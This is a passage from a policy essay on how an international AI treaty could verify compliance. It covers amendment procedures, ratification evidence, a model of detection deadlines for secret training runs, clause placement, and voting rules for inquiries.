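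The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quick procedure for making technical changes to its annexes. It excludes some parts of the annexes, but not the rules on investigating alleged attacks. If members disagree about whether a change is technical, the Conference can decide by a two-thirds vote. In 2018, supporters of attribution could perhaps have tried to add it to those rules as a technical change. That would have stretched the meaning of "technical", and opponents would have had good reason to complain. An AI treaty should state which parts of each annex its quick procedure covers.

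### Whether strict terms keep states out

Governments often water down a treaty because they expect a strict one to attract fewer members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this expectation by counting how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. They controlled for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

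| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring provisions | No significant difference |
| Enforcement provisions | No significant difference |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance to developing countries | 648% more |

Monitoring provisions did not seem to deter governments from joining. However, Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty had such provisions, and they concede that many may have existed only on paper. Governments have little reason to avoid a treaty over inspections they don't expect to happen. The sample also leaves out agreements that governments failed to conclude, perhaps because the terms were too strict.

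Two members of the same team later found stronger evidence of a deterrent effect. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, followed about 160 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and dispute settlement. The odds that a given country would ratify a treaty in a given year were almost 24 percent lower for hard treaties than for others. Because the measure combines the three features, it cannot show how much of the effect came from monitoring.

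Countries whose legislatures must approve treaties by a supermajority were also less likely to ratify. The United States is one of them, since treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. This is another reason to put technical limits in an annex that members can change without another ratification.

Evidence from trade is also inconclusive. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, notes that the few studies comparing different agreements find little support for a trade-off between how strict an agreement is and how many countries join.

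All this research is about how many countries join, but an AI treaty needs the United States and China in particular. It could survive with 30 percent fewer members if both joined, but would achieve little if either stayed out. Spilker and Koubi expect strict terms to matter less where members can retaliate in kind. That would apply to AI, because either country could resume development if the other cheated.

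Arms control is probably a closer comparison than the environment, and it is less encouraging. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

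Data centres have a similar problem, because the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley warns that better analysis makes this worse, since a government must consider what a rival could learn by using future AI systems to study today's inspection records. A country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the race has little reason to give its rival any warning.

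The Chemical Weapons Convention is one good precedent for major powers joining a treaty without a veto over inspections. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it, though none of them can block a challenge inspection alone. But they had probably decided that they could do without chemical weapons when they joined, and members have been reluctant to request challenge inspections. The three countries may value AI far more, and may expect that inspectors would come under an AI treaty.

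If the two leading states insist on a veto, drafters should try to make it apply only after investigators have reported their findings. Each state could then block sanctions but not the report. Alternatively, the treaty could let the two states stop an inquiry only if both agree. Either compromise would require them to give up less than losing every veto, and neither would let an accused government act alone to stop an investigation of itself.

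### How soon a finding must come

Investigators have to report while other governments can still respond. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time there would be before a cheating country caught up. In the model, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop developing more capable AI. Both keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the trailing country starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs only 5.7.

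The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but the leader has less and less time to react. A ten-month investigation would finish in time if it began on the first day of the agreement, but too late if it began a year later. Governments also need time to act on the report, so detection and response together must take less time than the other country needs to catch up.

Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being stopped gets 3.2, and one that investigators catch in time ends up in the race. If *p* is the chance of catching it in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

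2.5 ≥ 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*).

This means *p* must be at least 0.32. If investigators detect cheating an average of *m* times a month, their chance of detecting it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032, which means an average wait of at most 31 months for a finding. With a 5.7-month window, *m* must be at least 0.067, which means an average wait of at most 15 months.

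Monitoring in the example costs each country 27 times *m*. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* cannot exceed 0.056. At that rate, investigators need a window of at least 6.9 months to deter cheating. The window shrinks to this length after 18.9 months, and from then on enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while a two-month delay in responding shortens it to 10.9 months.

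Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model assumes that findings are always true and that overtaking the leader decides the contest, even though in the same simulation a leader that waits out a 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced level first. Monitoring can also be enough to deter cheating and still miss most attempts. If investigators have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat, 68 percent of attempts would succeed. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring even at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for.

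The general result is easier to believe than the dates. As long as countries keep adding chips during a pause, a secret project started later will take less time, and a fixed investigation deadline will eventually be too late.

By this measure, most of the IIT's work would have come too late, though an inquiry like the OSCE's nine-week mission on prisoners of war would be fast enough. An AI treaty could split each investigation into two stages. Within weeks, investigators would publish an alert that a banned run appeared to be under way at a particular site, so that other governments could demand a halt and prepare to respond. The investigators could then take a year or more to establish who ordered the run and what the government knew, findings that members would need before imposing penalties. A false alert could restart the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

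### Where each clause belongs

The table shows what drafters would gain and lose by putting each part of the verification function in the treaty text, in an annex that can be amended quickly, or in a later decision by the members.

| Clause | Treaty text | Amendable annex | Members' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to open an inquiry | Applies to every member from the start; hard to repair if the drafting is poor | Easier to repair; opponents could narrow it during a case | Members can fit it to the case; they vote knowing who the suspect is |
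| Access duties | Refusal is a clear breach; drafters cannot foresee every kind of site | Can cover new hardware; each update reopens the bargain | Quick; states that voted no may deny that new duties bind them |
| Evidence standard | The same for every accused state; may suit new kinds of evidence badly | Can follow new technical methods; less stable | Flexible; members could raise it to protect an ally |
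| Funding formula | Opponents cannot vote the money away; shares may become unfair | Shares can follow changes in wealth; more frequent disputes | Members control spending; opponents get a regular chance to block it |
| Appointment of the head | Rules for a deadlock are known in advance; hard to change | Easier to adjust; a majority could rewrite the rules to remove someone | Members choose a person they trust; a bloc can leave the post empty |
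| Technical limits | The firmest commitment; soon out of date | Can follow the technology; constant lobbying | Can respond to a surprise; easy to relax under commercial pressure |
| Review date | Members cannot avoid it; may fall at a bad moment | Can become more frequent; less certain | Members can choose a good moment; they can also keep postponing it |
| Withdrawal | Governments know the terms before joining; notice may become too long or short | Notice can follow the technology; governments do not know what they are accepting | Can fit each case; members could trap a rival or release a friend |

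The treaty's text should include the power to open an inquiry, because if members leave it until later, they will be voting on a particular suspect. Any member should be able to request an inquiry, and the staff should have to open one when their own monitoring points to a breach. The inquiry would go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it. The text should also require investigators to name those responsible, which the Chemical Weapons Convention never required.

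The treaty's text should also include the duty to admit inspectors and limits on what they may learn. Daley suggests that an inspected state should be able to check what data inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. That guarantee would make the duty easier to accept, so members should not be able to remove either by the quick procedure. The inspection methods can go in an annex, which members could update as new chips appear or as AI systems get better at extracting information from old records. Daley wants governments, companies and scientists to test these methods together in short cycles before negotiators settle their positions.

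The text should set a lower standard of evidence for an alert than for a full attribution. "Reasonable grounds" would be enough for a full attribution, as it is for the IIT. An annex could explain how to treat chip logs, power records and other technical evidence.

The treaty should set out how members share the cost and keep last year's budget in force if they cannot agree on a new one. Members can decide the size of the budget. These rules would prevent opponents from ending the investigations by blocking a budget, but they would not make a large contributor pay its dues. If it withheld them, only a reserve big enough to cover its share for a year or so would keep the inspectors working.

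Members have to choose the head of the organisation themselves, but the text should set the majority they need and specify who takes over if they fail to reach it. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the Executive Council could reappoint the Director-General once, after four years. A head who wants a second term has a reason not to offend the United States or China, since either could block it. A single term of six or seven years would remove that incentive.

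An annex helps most with technical limits. Scher and colleagues set three: 10^24 operations for training a new model, 10^23 for further training of an existing one, and 10^22 for runs that governments must report. An annex could lower all three by a fixed factor each year unless members voted otherwise. If that factor matched the threefold yearly rate of progress, the 10^24 limit would fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. The limits would then roughly keep up with the technology even if members failed to agree.

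A sudden discovery would need a faster response. Scher and colleagues allow 30-day emergency changes. Drafters could go further and let a stricter limit stay in force for, say, six months unless two-thirds of the members rejected it. Companies would object that an official could freeze their work for that long. Their complaint is fair, and it is a reason to restrict the power to clear emergencies.

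The text should require regular reviews and say that investigations continue if a review ends in disagreement. Gan's model suggests reviewing deadlines for alerts at least once a year, or having an annex shorten them automatically as computing power grows.

The text should also include terms for withdrawal. Finke notes that under general treaty law, members of a treaty with no withdrawal clause usually cannot leave unless they intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A government with no legal way out might break the agreement instead. Finke proposes four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice period in about seven out of ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study.

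Drafters could add that a state that gives notice of withdrawal while under investigation stays bound until the inquiry ends, for perhaps a year at most. Finke describes a similar rule in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, under which a state that gives notice during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, so it is unclear whether a great power would accept such a rule.

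### A vote among forty parties

Suppose that an AI treaty has 40 parties and one of them is suspected of a secret training run. An inquiry is favored by 26 parties and opposed by 10, and 4 abstain. Whether it goes ahead depends on the treaty's rule for authorizing inquiries.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open by two-thirds of those voting | 24 of 36 | The inquiry opens |
| Open by two-thirds of all parties | 27 of 40 | No inquiry, by one vote |
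| Open by consensus | No votes against | No inquiry |
| Open by two-thirds, with vetoes | 24 of 36, and no veto | No inquiry if one of the 10 has a veto |
| Open on request unless three-quarters of all parties stop it | 30 of 40 to stop it | The inquiry opens |
| Renew every year by two-thirds of those voting | 24 of 36 | Ends if three supporters change sides |
| Close only by two-thirds of those voting | 24 of 36 to close it | Continues unless 14 supporters change sides |

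Under annual renewal, the inquiry would end if three supporters switched sides, because it would then have 23 of 36 votes, one short of two-thirds. It would also end if seven supporters abstained, because 19 of 29 is just under two-thirds. If the inquiry has no end date, its opponents need 24 votes to close it and have 10.

A rich country under suspicion could probably win over three small governments by offering them chips or cheap access to its models, and under annual renewal it could try again every year. Winning over 14 governments would be much harder. But a standing inquiry that needed a two-thirds vote for its budget every year would be no safer than a renewable one, because the same three defections would cut off its funding.

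Under the standing rule, if the investigators made a serious mistake and 13 of their 26 supporters turned against them, the inquiry would continue even though 23 of the 36 parties voting wanted it closed. A treaty that makes investigators this hard to remove should therefore let independent experts review and correct disputed findings. The evidence from environmental treaties suggests that such a procedure might also attract members.

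### Who would still want an end date

The ten opponents in the example would prefer annual renewal, and so would any government that expects to be suspected of a violation or to defend an ally that is.

Finke suggests setting a fixed end date for the limits while experts work out better conditions for lifting them. Finke thinks such a date is a poor guide to whether the danger has passed, but rates it highly for being clear and familiar to governments.

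A country in the lead might want an end date if its time to respond shrinks every month, as in Gan's model. It may then prefer a planned restart to an agreement that no longer protects it.

People worried about state surveillance perhaps have the strongest case for renewable mandates. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse powers to monitor training runs and track researchers. They argue that a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more, but someone who agrees might still want those powers to lapse unless legislators renewed them.

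The reasons for an end date mostly apply to the limits and the surveillance that goes with them, so the investigators could stay longer. When the limits expire, each country will want to know whether the others started restricted work early. If the United States and China will sign only a treaty with an end date, drafters could apply that date to the limits and give investigators another two or three years to finish open cases and look into breaches committed before it.
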